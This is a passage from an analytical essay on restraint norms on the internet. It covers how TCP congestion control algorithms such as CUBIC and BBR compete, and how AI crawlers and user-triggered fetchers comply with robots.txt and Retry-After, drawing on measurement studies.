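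The people who maintain Linux therefore make the decision to hold back, so a million servers running CUBIC are not evidence of a million such decisions. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol? (2025)* describes how they would change the default. No single body has the final say. Developers look for consensus, based mostly on performance tests, and one criterion is that an algorithm must work without anyone replacing their home router.

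This explanation leaves open why the maintainers chose a restrained algorithm. One plausible reason is that they had more to lose than any single operator. If most servers run the same software, an aggressive default mainly hurts the maintainers' own users, whereas a lone operator who switches to a more aggressive algorithm harms strangers.

The default changed, though, when CUBIC displaced Reno. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) attributes this partly to CUBIC being more aggressive and "not very friendly" to Reno flows. Operators who cared about speed had little choice but to switch too. The new default still restrained senders, but less than Reno had.

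Operating systems are also losing some control over how senders respond to congestion. QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, usually runs inside the application, where a company can change the congestion control without touching the operating system. In *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) list eleven organisations' QUIC versions of CUBIC, with scores from 0 to 0.95 for how closely each behaves like the Linux version. A low score means that one can no longer infer much about a sender's behaviour from the name "CUBIC", not that the sender is more aggressive. But when they tested 20,000 popular websites in 2023, only about 9 per cent responded to QUIC.

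### Whether senders refrained

BBR is the best test of whether large operators held back when they had an alternative, because its first version could take far more than an equal share. Mishra, Sun and colleagues found in *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (2019) that 22 per cent of the 20,000 most popular websites used some form of BBR, and that these sites carried an estimated 40 per cent or more of internet traffic. They expected BBR to replace CUBIC as the dominant algorithm. The companies that adopted it, including Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify, most often said they did so for better throughput.

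The changes in later versions do not always protect CUBIC. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024), in *BBRv3 in the public Internet*, ran one BBRv3 flow against five CUBIC flows on a link of 100 megabits per second with a 100-millisecond round trip. The BBRv3 flow got 97 per cent of the bandwidth, compared with an equal share of 17 per cent. It got more than 99 per cent when the routers marked packets to warn of congestion. In the tests by Ware, Zhang and colleagues on a slower link, one BBRv3 flow did little harm to five CUBIC flows. Zeynali and colleagues think the lack of an agreed way to test algorithms explains much of the gap between their findings and Google's.

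The most recent broad censuses date from 2023, and they contradict each other. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues built a tool called Nebby, which downloads a large page through a deliberately slow connection and identifies the algorithm from how the amount of data in transit rises and falls. In measurements from Ohio, 41 per cent of the 20,000 sites used CUBIC, 9 per cent used a version of Reno and 15.5 per cent used BBR, down from 18 per cent in 2019. Nebby could not identify the algorithm at another 17.5 per cent. Only about half the sites had been on the 2019 list, so some of BBR's decline may come from the change in sample. But some sites, including the BBC's, had switched back from BBR to CUBIC, and Cloudflare hosted many of them.

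*CCAnalyzer* (Ware, Philip and colleagues, 2024) measured 10,000 popular sites that autumn and found almost the opposite. It matched about 3,270 sites to a known algorithm. Of these, 2,839 used the first version of BBR and only 360 used CUBIC. A third of the 10,000 never responded properly to the test, and others were too far away or too slow to measure.

The two teams disagree even about the same companies. Ware, Philip and colleagues found BBR at 1,595 sites hosted by Cloudflare and CUBIC at six, although the Nebby team had found Cloudflare's sites moving to CUBIC. Ware's team also found BBR at most of the Akamai sites they could classify, where the Nebby team had found an undocumented algorithm. The teams used different lists of sites and downloaded them differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Cloudflare alone hosted 3,507 of the 10,000 sites in the second census, so one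 company's settings can greatly change the number of websites counted as using each algorithm.

More recent work has not settled the matter. Kaneria, Ware and Seshan (2025) found in *VCCAnalyzer* that video services still differ in how they control congestion. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) describes CUBIC as dominant and the first version of BBR as widely deployed.

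Traffic is a better guide than the number of sites to what other flows meet on a shared link. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues combined their results with an outside estimate of the traffic that the largest services carry:

| Service | Share of internet traffic | Algorithm found in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.9% | BBRv3 |
| Netflix | 13.7% | Reno |
| Facebook | 6.5% | CUBIC |
| Apple | 4.6% | Akamai's undocumented algorithm |
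| Disney+ | 4.5% | CUBIC |
| Amazon | 4.2% | BBRv1 |
| TikTok | 3.9% | Similar to Akamai's |
| Prime Video | 2.7% | BBRv2 |
| Hulu | 2.4% | Akamai's undocumented algorithm |

Netflix carried about as much traffic as Google and surely had the resources to change its congestion control algorithm, but it used Reno, the gentlest of the well-known ones. Google and Amazon used BBR. Akamai's algorithm typically sent at a fixed rate for several seconds and then backed off, and neither lost packets nor a full link seemed to trigger the backoff. None of this shows how many connections each service opens.

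So it is only partly true that senders held back. Some of the largest replaced the old rule with one that suited them better, without waiting for the IETF's approval. But BBR keeps some restraint, whereas the equilibrium with SACK would require senders to abandon it. Even BBR's first version limits the data in transit to twice what it estimates the path can hold.

### An advantage that shrinks as it spreads

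Mishra, Tiu and Leong offer a reason other than goodwill why BBR might never take over completely. They treat the choice of algorithm as a game in which websites share one link, and each picks CUBIC or BBR for its flow to get as much throughput as possible.

When only a few flows use BBR, each gets more than an equal share of the link, but this advantage disappears when all of them use it, because there are no other flows to take capacity from. Between these extremes, the model treats the BBR flows as one large flow, whose total share grows more slowly than the number of flows in it. The average BBR flow can therefore get less than the average CUBIC flow before all the flows have switched. The invented figures below, for ten flows on a link of 100 megabits per second, show what happens then.

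| Flows using BBR | Each BBR flow gets | Each CUBIC flow gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 10 | – |

With seven BBR flows, no flow would gain by switching. A CUBIC flow that switched to BBR would raise the number of BBR flows to eight and get 9.6 instead of 10, while a BBR flow that switched to CUBIC would reduce it to six and get 8.5. This is a Nash equilibrium with both algorithms in use. If BBR's average never fell below an equal share, some CUBIC flow would always gain by switching, and the only equilibrium would be BBR everywhere.

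The model predicted BBR's throughput to within 5 per cent over a wide range of queue sizes. Mishra, Tiu and Leong then tested every possible split of 50 flows between BBR and CUBIC, at two link speeds and three round-trip times, and looked for splits from which no flow would gain by switching. They found mixed equilibria, in which some flows used each algorithm, where the model predicted them, except when the router's queue was very long. Longer queues generally favoured CUBIC. In a further test with 30 flows of three round-trip times, the flows that did best with CUBIC were always those with the shortest round trips. BBRv2, which is less aggressive than the first version, left more room for CUBIC.

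The proof assumes that all flows have the same round-trip time, that only two algorithms compete, and that senders care only about throughput. The experiments used long transfers and at most 50 flows, and Mishra, Tiu and Leong acknowledge that busy links carry far more flows than that. They defend the assumption of equal round-trip times by pointing out that most traffic comes from servers close to the user. They also argue that delay would rarely change the choice of algorithm, because flows in the same queue suffer the same delay whichever one they use.

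Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers at Google, objected to the focus on long, steady transfers in a mailing-list thread that Taht (2022) started and named after the paper, *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* Real links also carry web pages and other short flows, and each burst can cause losses. Cardwell calculated that on a typical home connection, with a 30-millisecond round trip and a fair share of 25 megabits per second, CUBIC can't use its full share if new flows cause losses more often than about every two seconds. He wrote that BBR is designed to withstand such losses, not to beat CUBIC in a contest between long transfers.

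If that is right, part of BBR's advantage comes from capacity that CUBIC leaves idle. This part need not shrink as BBR spreads, and an operator who switches to BBR to use that capacity takes none from anyone else. Another participant asked whether the arrival of a new flow is a good reason for existing flows to slow down. Cardwell agreed that it is, but objected to how Reno and CUBIC do it, since they make the same cut whether they lose one packet in a round trip or many.

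Later experiments have also made the stable mixture look less secure. Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023), in *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*, found settings in which every sender would end up using BBR. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, tested every mix of BBR and CUBIC among ten flows on a link of 100 megabits per second. The BBR flows consistently took more than their proportional share, most of all when they were in the minority. By the reasoning of Mishra, Tiu and Leong, the only stable outcome in this setting would be for every flow to use BBR.

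Scherrer and colleagues attribute the model's errors to its assumption that the flows reach a steady state. Every ten seconds or so, BBR nearly stops sending so that the queue can empty and it can measure the shortest round trip. If CUBIC's packets are still in the queue, BBR overestimates the round trip, in one case by about 34 per cent. It then keeps more data in transit, which reduces CUBIC's share until the next measurement. By then CUBIC has few packets in the queue, so BBR measures correctly and sends less, and CUBIC's share grows again. A steady-state model can't represent this oscillation. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, retested the main models and found that BBRv3 departs from their predictions.

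BBR's advantage does shrink in many settings, but how much depends on queue lengths, round-trip times and the version of BBR. Nebby's results suggest that some operators take local conditions into account. About 7 per cent of sites used CUBIC in Mumbai or São Paulo and BBR everywhere else, and Amazon's site used CUBIC only in Mumbai.

### Whether restraint still matters

All of this assumes that congestion control algorithms (CCAs) compete for capacity. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) suggests that on today's internet they rarely do. Two flows compete only if they share a bottleneck and wait in the same queue there. Brown and colleagues think this has become uncommon, for three reasons.

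- **Isolation.** Internet providers limit customers to the speed they pay for and keep their traffic apart. One study they cite found routers discarding traffic above a set rate on 7 per cent of the paths it measured, and mobile networks already separate flows. Google centrally allocates capacity on its private network.
- **Spare capacity.** Many providers upgrade the links between networks to keep them below 60 to 70 per cent full. A customer's own connection is then the only likely bottleneck.
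- **Limited demand.** Most flows are too short for the algorithm to affect them. Most of the data is video, which needs only a certain speed. Even streamed video games use no more than 20 to 30 megabits per second, less than many home connections offer.

A network can still be congested without any such competition. When Netflix's traffic overloaded its links to the American internet provider Comcast in 2014, the companies resolved the dispute by signing a commercial agreement and adding capacity. No choice of algorithm could have fixed the congestion, because total demand exceeded the links' capacity.

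To see whether their idea fitted real traffic, Brown and colleagues took 9,894 speed tests that internet users had run in June 2023. A test whose speed changed partway through might have been competing with another flow. They first discarded tests that could not show this or were unlikely to have met any competition:

| Step | Tests |
|---|---|
| Starting set | 9,894 |
| Too few data points | −5,761 |
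| Held back at some point by the application or the receiver | −4,008 |
| Probably on a mobile network | −90 |
| Left | 35 |

Most of the 35 rarely changed speed. Brown and colleagues considered this initial but not conclusive support. The servers ran CUBIC or BBR throughout, so the data can't show whether a more aggressive sender would have got more bandwidth. Many of the flows changed speed at least once, and the tests don't cover every path on the internet.

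Other reasons for caution remain. More than half the tests dropped out because they had too little data, which isn't evidence about competition either way, so the 35 are better compared with the 4,133 that remained. The filters also excluded any test that waited for the application at any point, even if it competed with other traffic the rest of the time. Brown and colleagues classed a test as mobile if its round-trip time varied by at least 100 milliseconds, which a queue full of other senders' packets can also cause. They proposed a better experiment, in which the test varies its own speed to measure whether other traffic on the link reacts.

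Brown and colleagues accept that competition continues in some places. Providers mostly separate customers from one another, but a software update and a video call in the same home may still share a queue. Nebby found competition within a single web page on Apple TV's site, where a CUBIC flow carrying a banner advertisement slowed the BBR flow carrying the video. However, Nebby's artificially slow connection may have caused the conflict. Brown and colleagues also leave open what happens on very slow links in rural areas and poorer countries.

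New TCP rules ended the internet's collapses of the 1980s, so isolation can't explain that recovery. It may explain why there were no similar collapses when large companies began to write their own rules. Brown and colleagues suggest that companies developed more aggressive algorithms partly in response to growing isolation, which would mean that restraint weakened because it no longer protected anyone.

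### What happens when a new kind of sender arrives

If senders held back mainly because of software defaults, a new kind of sender will be as restrained as the software it is built from, because most operators will never change the settings. Behaviour will shift suddenly when the maintainer of a popular package or a large hosting company makes a different choice, and a new sender that doesn't use the common software won't have its restrained defaults. QUIC fits this prediction, because its developers each wrote their own congestion control and the results vary widely.

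If senders held back mainly because they had little to gain from aggression, then whether that restraint survives depends on how much an aggressive newcomer gains and whether the gain lasts. Operators with many flows will switch first, because they can make the change once for all of them. The aggressive behaviour will spread until switching no longer brings an advantage, which may leave a stable mixture of aggressive and gentle senders, as Mishra, Tiu and Leong predict for BBR. If the gain doesn't shrink as more senders adopt the behaviour, the gentler ones will disappear.

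If isolation, spare capacity and limited demand were the main reasons senders did little harm to one another, a greedy new program will also do little harm wherever those conditions hold, and appeals to restraint will change little there. It will do harm where many programs share a queue, and the harm will be worst if the program, unlike a video stream, can use as much capacity as it is given.

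## Crawler etiquette: robots.txt and requests to slow down

A TCP sender has to infer from missing packets that it should slow down, but a website owner can ask a program explicitly. The owner can make the request in advance in Koster's robots.txt file or, when the server is short of capacity, send a reply asking the program to come back later.

### How robots.txt works

The file is plain text and always has the same address, the site's name followed by "/robots.txt", so a crawler can find it without help. Here is an invented example:

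```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/final/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The IETF calls each block a group. It consists of one or more user-agent lines, which name programs, followed by rules. A crawler follows only the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if none does.

GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data for its models. Every address on a site begins with a slash, so the first group asks GPTBot to fetch nothing. Other crawlers may fetch anything outside the drafts folder. They may also fetch the final drafts inside it, because the longer rule applies when two rules match the same address.

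For the crawler it names, a named group replaces the general one. If the owner wrote a group for Googlebot, Google's search crawler, containing only "Allow: /", Googlebot could fetch the drafts without any required delay between requests.

Many sites use a crawl delay in robots.txt to ask crawlers to wait between requests, for example for 30 seconds. The crawl delay is not in the official standard, so a crawler can ignore it and still follow the standard.

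The crawler alone applies the rules in robots.txt. It has to fetch the file, find the right group and check every address before requesting it. The IETF's *RFC 9309*, which turned Koster's proposal into a standard in 2022, describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". Disallowing a page therefore doesn't stop a crawler from opening it.

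Site owners often leave robots.txt to someone else. *Who sets the consent signal?*, a study from November 2026, cites an estimate that publishing software and search-optimization tools generate at least 10 per cent of robots.txt files. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues found that eight hosting companies ran more than three quarters of the 1,182 artists' websites they examined. One company, Carbonmade, disallowed two AI crawlers on every site it hosted. Squarespace offered a switch for disallowing AI crawlers, and 17 per cent of the artists on Squarespace had turned it on. A ban may therefore reflect a hosting company's default, much as a server usually runs CUBIC because Linux's maintainers chose it.

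The absence of a ban is also weak evidence of what a site's owner wants. The standard lets crawlers treat a missing robots.txt file as permission to fetch everything, but 59 per cent of the 203 artists Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of the file. After reading an explanation, three quarters of those artists said they would probably use it.

### Status codes and Retry-After

Every response from a web server carries a three-digit status code. Code 429, "Too Many Requests", means this client has asked too often. arXiv's server sent this code to the literature review agent described earlier. Code 503, "Service Unavailable", means the server can't handle the request at the moment, whoever sent it. With either code, the server can send a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the time to try again. Engineers call this kind of waiting "backoff".

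A server enforces its limit by answering a request with a 429 instead of the page, but waiting before the next try is voluntary. A client that retries at once makes the server do the work of refusing it again, and it may get the page ahead of clients that waited.

*DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites filled mostly with machine-written text, describes a fully compliant crawler. It obeyed robots.txt and gave the address of a page with contact details. It waited a minute between requests to the same site, the pace Koster recommended in 1993. It stopped crawling a site after three connection errors in a row and loaded at most 640 pages from any one site. At that pace, loading 640 pages takes more than ten hours, which is usually acceptable for research but too long for a person waiting for an answer.

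### Pages in exchange for visitors

A crawler that shows restraint collects fewer pages and takes longer. Search engines are usually said to have accepted this because they were trading with the sites. The search engine copied pages and sent back readers, who might see an advertisement or buy something. In *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, Belson and Rhea write that the older search crawlers scanned a site's content a couple of times or less for every visitor they sent. Both work for Cloudflare, which relays and protects the traffic of about a fifth of all websites.

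Either party could end the trade, and a site owner could do so by adding two lines to robots.txt. This resembles Sugden's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates as long as the other does. But a search engine loses almost nothing if one small site leaves, so the threat of leaving mattered only if many sites, or very important ones, might leave. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the incentives, not from a test of why search engines complied.

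A 2026 survey offers better evidence that site owners think in these terms. Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, surveyed 11,100 popular sites, and Andrews reports the results in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. For every site that explicitly allowed GPTBot, about five disallowed it. The ratio was 17 to one for Bytespider, which the Chinese company ByteDance uses to collect training data, and only two to one for OAI-SearchBot, which supplies ChatGPT's search results and can bring a site visitors.

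Cloudflare tracks the trade with a ratio. It counts the web pages that a company's programs fetch and divides them by the page visits that arrive with a Referer header, in which a browser names the site where the user clicked a link. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) gives the ratios month by month:

| Company | Pages per visitor, January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
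| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | No visitors counted |

In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, crawled about 127 times as many pages as Google for each visitor it sent to websites. Its ratio had still fallen greatly since January 2025, when it crawled about 287,000 pages per visitor, according to PPC Land's *Crawl-to-referral ratio*. SEOmator credits the fall during 2026 to the links that Claude now shows in its answers. Less crawling may also have helped, since the share of all crawler traffic from Anthropic's ClaudeBot fell from 19.5 per cent in July to 11.8 per cent in October. The ratio for Perplexity, an AI search company, rose because its crawling grew much faster than the number of visitors it sent.

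These ratios are upper limits because they miss clicks that arrive without a Referer header. Clicks in Claude's phone and desktop apps don't send one, and Belson and Rhea think the same is true of other companies' apps. Missing headers also account for most of the rise in OpenAI's ratio in October. SEOmator found that ChatGPT visits to SEOmator's site kept growing that month, while the share with the header fell from about half to almost none. The ratio also combines all of a company's programs, including training crawlers, which can't send anyone to a site.

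It is less clear how much Google's exchange of visitors for crawling has worsened for websites. Cloudflare's chief executive said in May 2025 that, over a decade, Google had gone from crawling two pages for every visitor it sent to crawling 15. PPC Land points out that Cloudflare's data put the figure at 5.4 for July 2025, and that Cloudflare has never explained the difference.

Sites can also benefit from AI crawlers in ways the ratio doesn't measure. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School which found that news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The researchers attributed most of the loss to the publishers being less visible in AI answers, rather than to lost clicks.

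### What the crawling costs

The Wikimedia Foundation's bandwidth use for images, videos and other media files grew by 50 per cent between January 2024 and the spring of 2025, according to Foundation figures reported in the IET's *AI scraper bots putting costly strain on Wikimedia infrastructure*. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, reprinted the Foundation's explanation that most of the growth came from programs collecting pictures for AI models.

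Bots made about 35 per cent of page views on Wikimedia sites but caused 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains why. The Foundation has two main data centres and five smaller ones that keep copies of popular pages close to readers. People mostly want the same pages at the same time, so a nearby copy usually serves them. A crawler works through every address, including pages that hardly anyone reads, so its requests more often go to a main data centre.

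The steady growth in crawling leaves less capacity for the sudden surges in human demand that the Foundation built its systems to absorb. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day. Many visitors also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, which doubled the Foundation's normal network traffic. In March 2026, *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) said that automated requests were still putting an "unsustainable load" on the servers, and announced limits across all the Foundation's programming interfaces. The Foundation, like arXiv, was moving towards enforcing limits instead of relying on crawlers to follow its requests.

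Much of the load that crawlers put on websites is unnecessary even for the crawlers' operators. Cloudflare estimates, according to PPC Land, that more than half the traffic from crawlers it considers legitimate goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

As the trade worsened, site owners began to ask more of crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that the share of reputable news sites disallowing at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025. Almost all of these rules covered the entire site. Koster wanted to protect weak servers, which a crawler could do by going slowly. A publisher that doesn't want its articles in a training set asks the operator to give up the pages altogether, which is a bigger concession than going slowly.

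### The Duke experiment

In their 2010 paper *The Ethicality of Web Crawlers*, Sun, Councill and Giles set up test sites with different robots.txt rules and scored the crawlers that visited. Most commercial crawlers behaved well overall, but many consistently broke or misread particular rules.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a much larger test at Duke University. They collected 3.9 million requests to 36 university websites over 40 days in early 2025 and identified 130 bots by the names the bots gave. On one busy site, they put up four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each:

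1. The university's usual file, which closed only three unimportant addresses and served as the baseline.
2. The same file with a crawl delay of 30 seconds.
3. A partial ban, which left open only one folder that scrapers often visited.
4. A full ban on every page.

At Duke's request, both bans exempted eight crawlers, most of them from search engines. The university was still letting search engines crawl its sites in return for visitors.

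Kim and colleagues scored compliance from 0 to 1. The score for the delay was the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the partial ban, it was the share of requests that went to the open folder or to robots.txt. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt counted as compliant. Average compliance was 0.62 for the delay, 0.31 for the partial ban and 0.26 for the full ban. Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules.

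These averages give more weight to bots that made more requests, so they don't show the share of bots that complied. Under a full ban, a bot that complies fetches only robots.txt, so it counts for little next to one that goes on to fetch pages. If nine bots each fetched only robots.txt, once, and a tenth fetched 91 pages, the average would be 0.09 even though nine of the ten bots had complied.

The scores for individual bots vary far more than the averages suggest. Of the 28 that Kim and colleagues list, 11 scored above 0.9 under the full ban and 14 scored below 0.1. Some of the best known were:

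| Bot | Promised to comply, according to Kim and colleagues | Delay | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot | Yes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User | Yes | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot | Yes | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
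| HeadlessChrome | Unknown | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

HeadlessChrome is a browser that runs without a window, which many scrapers use. Anyone can run it, so its score describes many unrelated operators.

Bots often scored high on the delay for reasons unrelated to the request. Many already left 30 seconds between visits under the baseline file, and a visitor that made only one request counted as fully compliant. When Kim and colleagues compared 27 bots with their own baselines, only six had become significantly more compliant with the delay, while twelve had become significantly more compliant with the full ban. This weakens the conclusion that bots comply less with stricter rules, although bots that were already slow had little room to improve, and some of the twelve still broke the ban most of the time. One of the six, the marketing company BrightEdge's crawler, never fetched robots.txt during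 the delay test, so something other than the file must have changed its pace.

Many bots couldn't have known about the new rules. Nine of 34 never fetched robots.txt during the delay test, and 15 of 47 never fetched it during each of the bans. On other Duke sites, fewer than 40 per cent of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. A bot that checks rarely may spend much of a two-week test following the previous version. That might explain why GPTBot and ChatGPT-User ignored the partial ban but obeyed the full one, though Kim and colleagues did not test this. Whether a crawler defied the rule or never read it matters little to the site's owner, but it helps predict what would improve compliance, because an operator who means to comply can make its crawler check more often.

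False names distorted the results less. Some programs call themselves Googlebot to get its privileges, and Kim and colleagues looked for such impostors by finding requests from networks that the named bot rarely used. They flagged 18 names, but only 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 requests looked suspicious, far too few to explain its crawl-delay score of 0.65. A simpler explanation is that the crawl delay isn't part of the standard. The university filtered out some impostors before they reached the sites, so false names may be more common elsewhere.

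### The San Diego experiment

Liu and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They built two small websites, one with a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers and one that disallowed AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the files, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and Applebot. Bytespider, whose operator had not promised to obey robots.txt, read the file and fetched the pages anyway.

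The ninth was ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. It visited once without reading robots.txt, and Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why, since nobody had asked ChatGPT about the site. When they did ask, it read the file and obeyed. Apart from that visit, all the visiting crawlers whose operators had promised to comply did so.

The two studies' results differ less than their summaries suggest. Six of the nine crawlers also appear on Duke's list. Under a full ban, Amazonbot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User scored 1.00 at Duke, and Bytespider scored almost zero. Duke's low average comes largely from programs the San Diego team did not count, such as general-purpose scraping tools and services that generate link previews in chat apps. The San Diego sites also kept the same rules throughout, so a crawler that rarely checked for changes could still comply.

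Applebot is the exception. It obeyed in San Diego but scored 0.04 at Duke, probably because, according to Apple's documentation, it follows the rules for Googlebot when a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Duke's bans named Googlebot and gave it free access, whereas the San Diego files either disallowed everyone or named Applebot. If that is the reason, Applebot was following a published policy that differs from the standard, and Duke's site owners could have kept it out by adding its name.

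The San Diego team's good result applies to a small group of crawlers, mostly run by large companies with public policies. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 crawlers run by other developers for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty of them never fetched robots.txt, and only one reliably read and obeyed it. This looks more like what Koster feared when he warned about robots in the hands of many users than like the small community he had praised. Liu and colleagues also recorded a promise by Perplexity to comply, while Kim and colleagues recorded none.

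### Measurements from 2026

For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues tested the programs that fetch pages for AI search services. Between September and November 2026, they asked the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (which makes the Grok models) about pages on two websites the researchers controlled, then read the servers' logs.

Anthropic's fetcher was the only one seen reading robots.txt, and it had read the file within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never read it. xAI's fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser, so Chen and colleagues would not have recognized any request it made for robots.txt. Both test sites allowed everything, so the results don't show whether any fetcher would obey a ban.

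They also sent 429 and 503 responses with a Retry-After header of ten seconds. No service waited and then tried again, but the services did different things:

- OpenAI's fetcher repeated its request before the ten seconds were up after a 503, and did not try again after a 429.
- Anthropic's fetcher gave up after one attempt in both cases.
- xAI's fetcher sent its usual burst of overlapping requests. It made a median of six requests per question, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

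Chen and colleagues describe all three as ignoring the header. That is fair to OpenAI's fetcher, which retried too early after the 503, but not to Anthropic's, which gave up after a single failure. Giving up spared the server further load but left the user's question unanswered. The problem with xAI's fetcher is its first burst of requests, which a header asking it to wait before retrying can't prevent.

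The services also reduced the load on websites by keeping copies of pages. OpenAI's reused a stored page for about half an hour, and Anthropic's and xAI's often did so for a day or more, even when a different customer asked. The services mostly disregarded the sites' instructions about how long a copy may be reused. Because one fetch could serve many people, site owners couldn't tell how many readers a page had.

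PPC Land (2026) reports that TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells licences for web content, found that about 15 per cent of AI page fetchers on European sites reached addresses the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, from the AI search company You.com, each did so on nearly half the sites that had named them. TollBit counts every such request as a violation, whatever the operator has promised. A fetcher that no site has named can't break a rule against it.

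ChatGPT-User had obeyed full bans in tests at both Duke and San Diego. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. The company now says the rules may not apply, because a person starts each request.

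## Whom the rule binds: crawlers, fetchers and agents

OpenAI withdrew its promise to apply robots.txt to ChatGPT-User by editing a phrase in its documentation. The old version covered three of its programs, and the new one named only the two that crawl for search and for training, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI said that site owners' robots.txt rules might not apply to ChatGPT-User, but it did not say that it would defy site owners.

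A norm can lapse in this way without anyone openly breaking it, because a new kind of actor falls outside its wording. Chen and colleagues cite a Cloudflare estimate that page fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025. Suppose a site gets 90 requests a day from crawlers, which follow robots.txt, and 10 from programs that fetch pages for AI assistants, which don't. The file governs 90 per cent of these requests. If the assistants' requests grow 15-fold and the crawlers' stay the same, it governs 90 out of 240, or 37.5 per cent, even though every crawler still obeys it.

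### Is a fetcher a browser?

A user-triggered fetcher loads a page because a person has just asked an AI service something. The argument for exempting it from robots.txt compares it to a browser. Browsers don't read the file, and nobody expects them to, because a person decides which page to open. Koster wrote the rule for robots that work through a site by following links, whereas a fetcher opens a page only in response to a person's request. OpenAI relies on this reasoning when it writes that ChatGPT-User "is not used for crawling the web in an automatic fashion".

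The standard's wording leaves open whether it covers fetches that a user triggers. It addresses crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention user-triggered fetches. Eichmann's ethic of 1994 gives some support to exempting them, since its request to respect site owners' limits applied only to service agents.

The public also has an interest in letting software read the web. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet. People use it to find, preserve and analyse what is online.

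The reply is that a fetcher does several things a browser doesn't. Chen and colleagues compare it to three older kinds of program. It fetches a page on demand, as a browser does. It then rewrites the page for a language model, much as some proxy servers used to shrink pages for slow phones. It may also keep the copy and use it to answer other customers, as a shared cache does. The person who asked may never see the page or its advertisements.

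A screen reader for blind people also passes pages through software, and few would say it needs permission from robots.txt, so passing a page through software can't decide the question. Storing the page and serving it to strangers is a more important difference, but the web already has a separate rule for stored copies. In the Cache-Control header, a site states whether and for how long others may reuse a page. The reply therefore shows that a fetcher's operator has duties that a browser's user lacks, but not that robots.txt sets those duties. It counts most against a company that claims a browser's exemption from robots.txt but ignores the rules for shared caches.

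### A pasted link, 200 pages and a shopping trip

The comparison with a browser works best when a user pastes a link into a chat, because the person has chosen the page and the server has to deliver it only once. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) nevertheless record a worry that people can get round a site's robots.txt by pasting addresses into models. One more page view does no harm if the site's ban is there to protect a weak server, but even a single pasted link defeats a ban meant to keep the text away from AI companies.

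A research agent that opens 200 pages is much closer to a crawler. The user chose the question, but the software chose the pages. If the pages are spread over 200 sites, the load on each server will be negligible. If they are all on one small site and the agent fetches them quickly, it behaves like the visitor that crashed Koster's server after 170 retrievals. The load is the same whether or not a person started the process, and people start ordinary crawls too. At Koster's pace of one page a minute, the agent would need more than three hours, so a company that sells quick answers has a strong reason to call its program a browser rather than a crawler.

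As a compromise, Chen and colleagues suggest that such agents could label their requests as essential to the answer or exploratory, so that an overloaded site could serve the essential ones first. The site would have to trust the labels, though, and an agent's operator would get faster service by marking everything essential.

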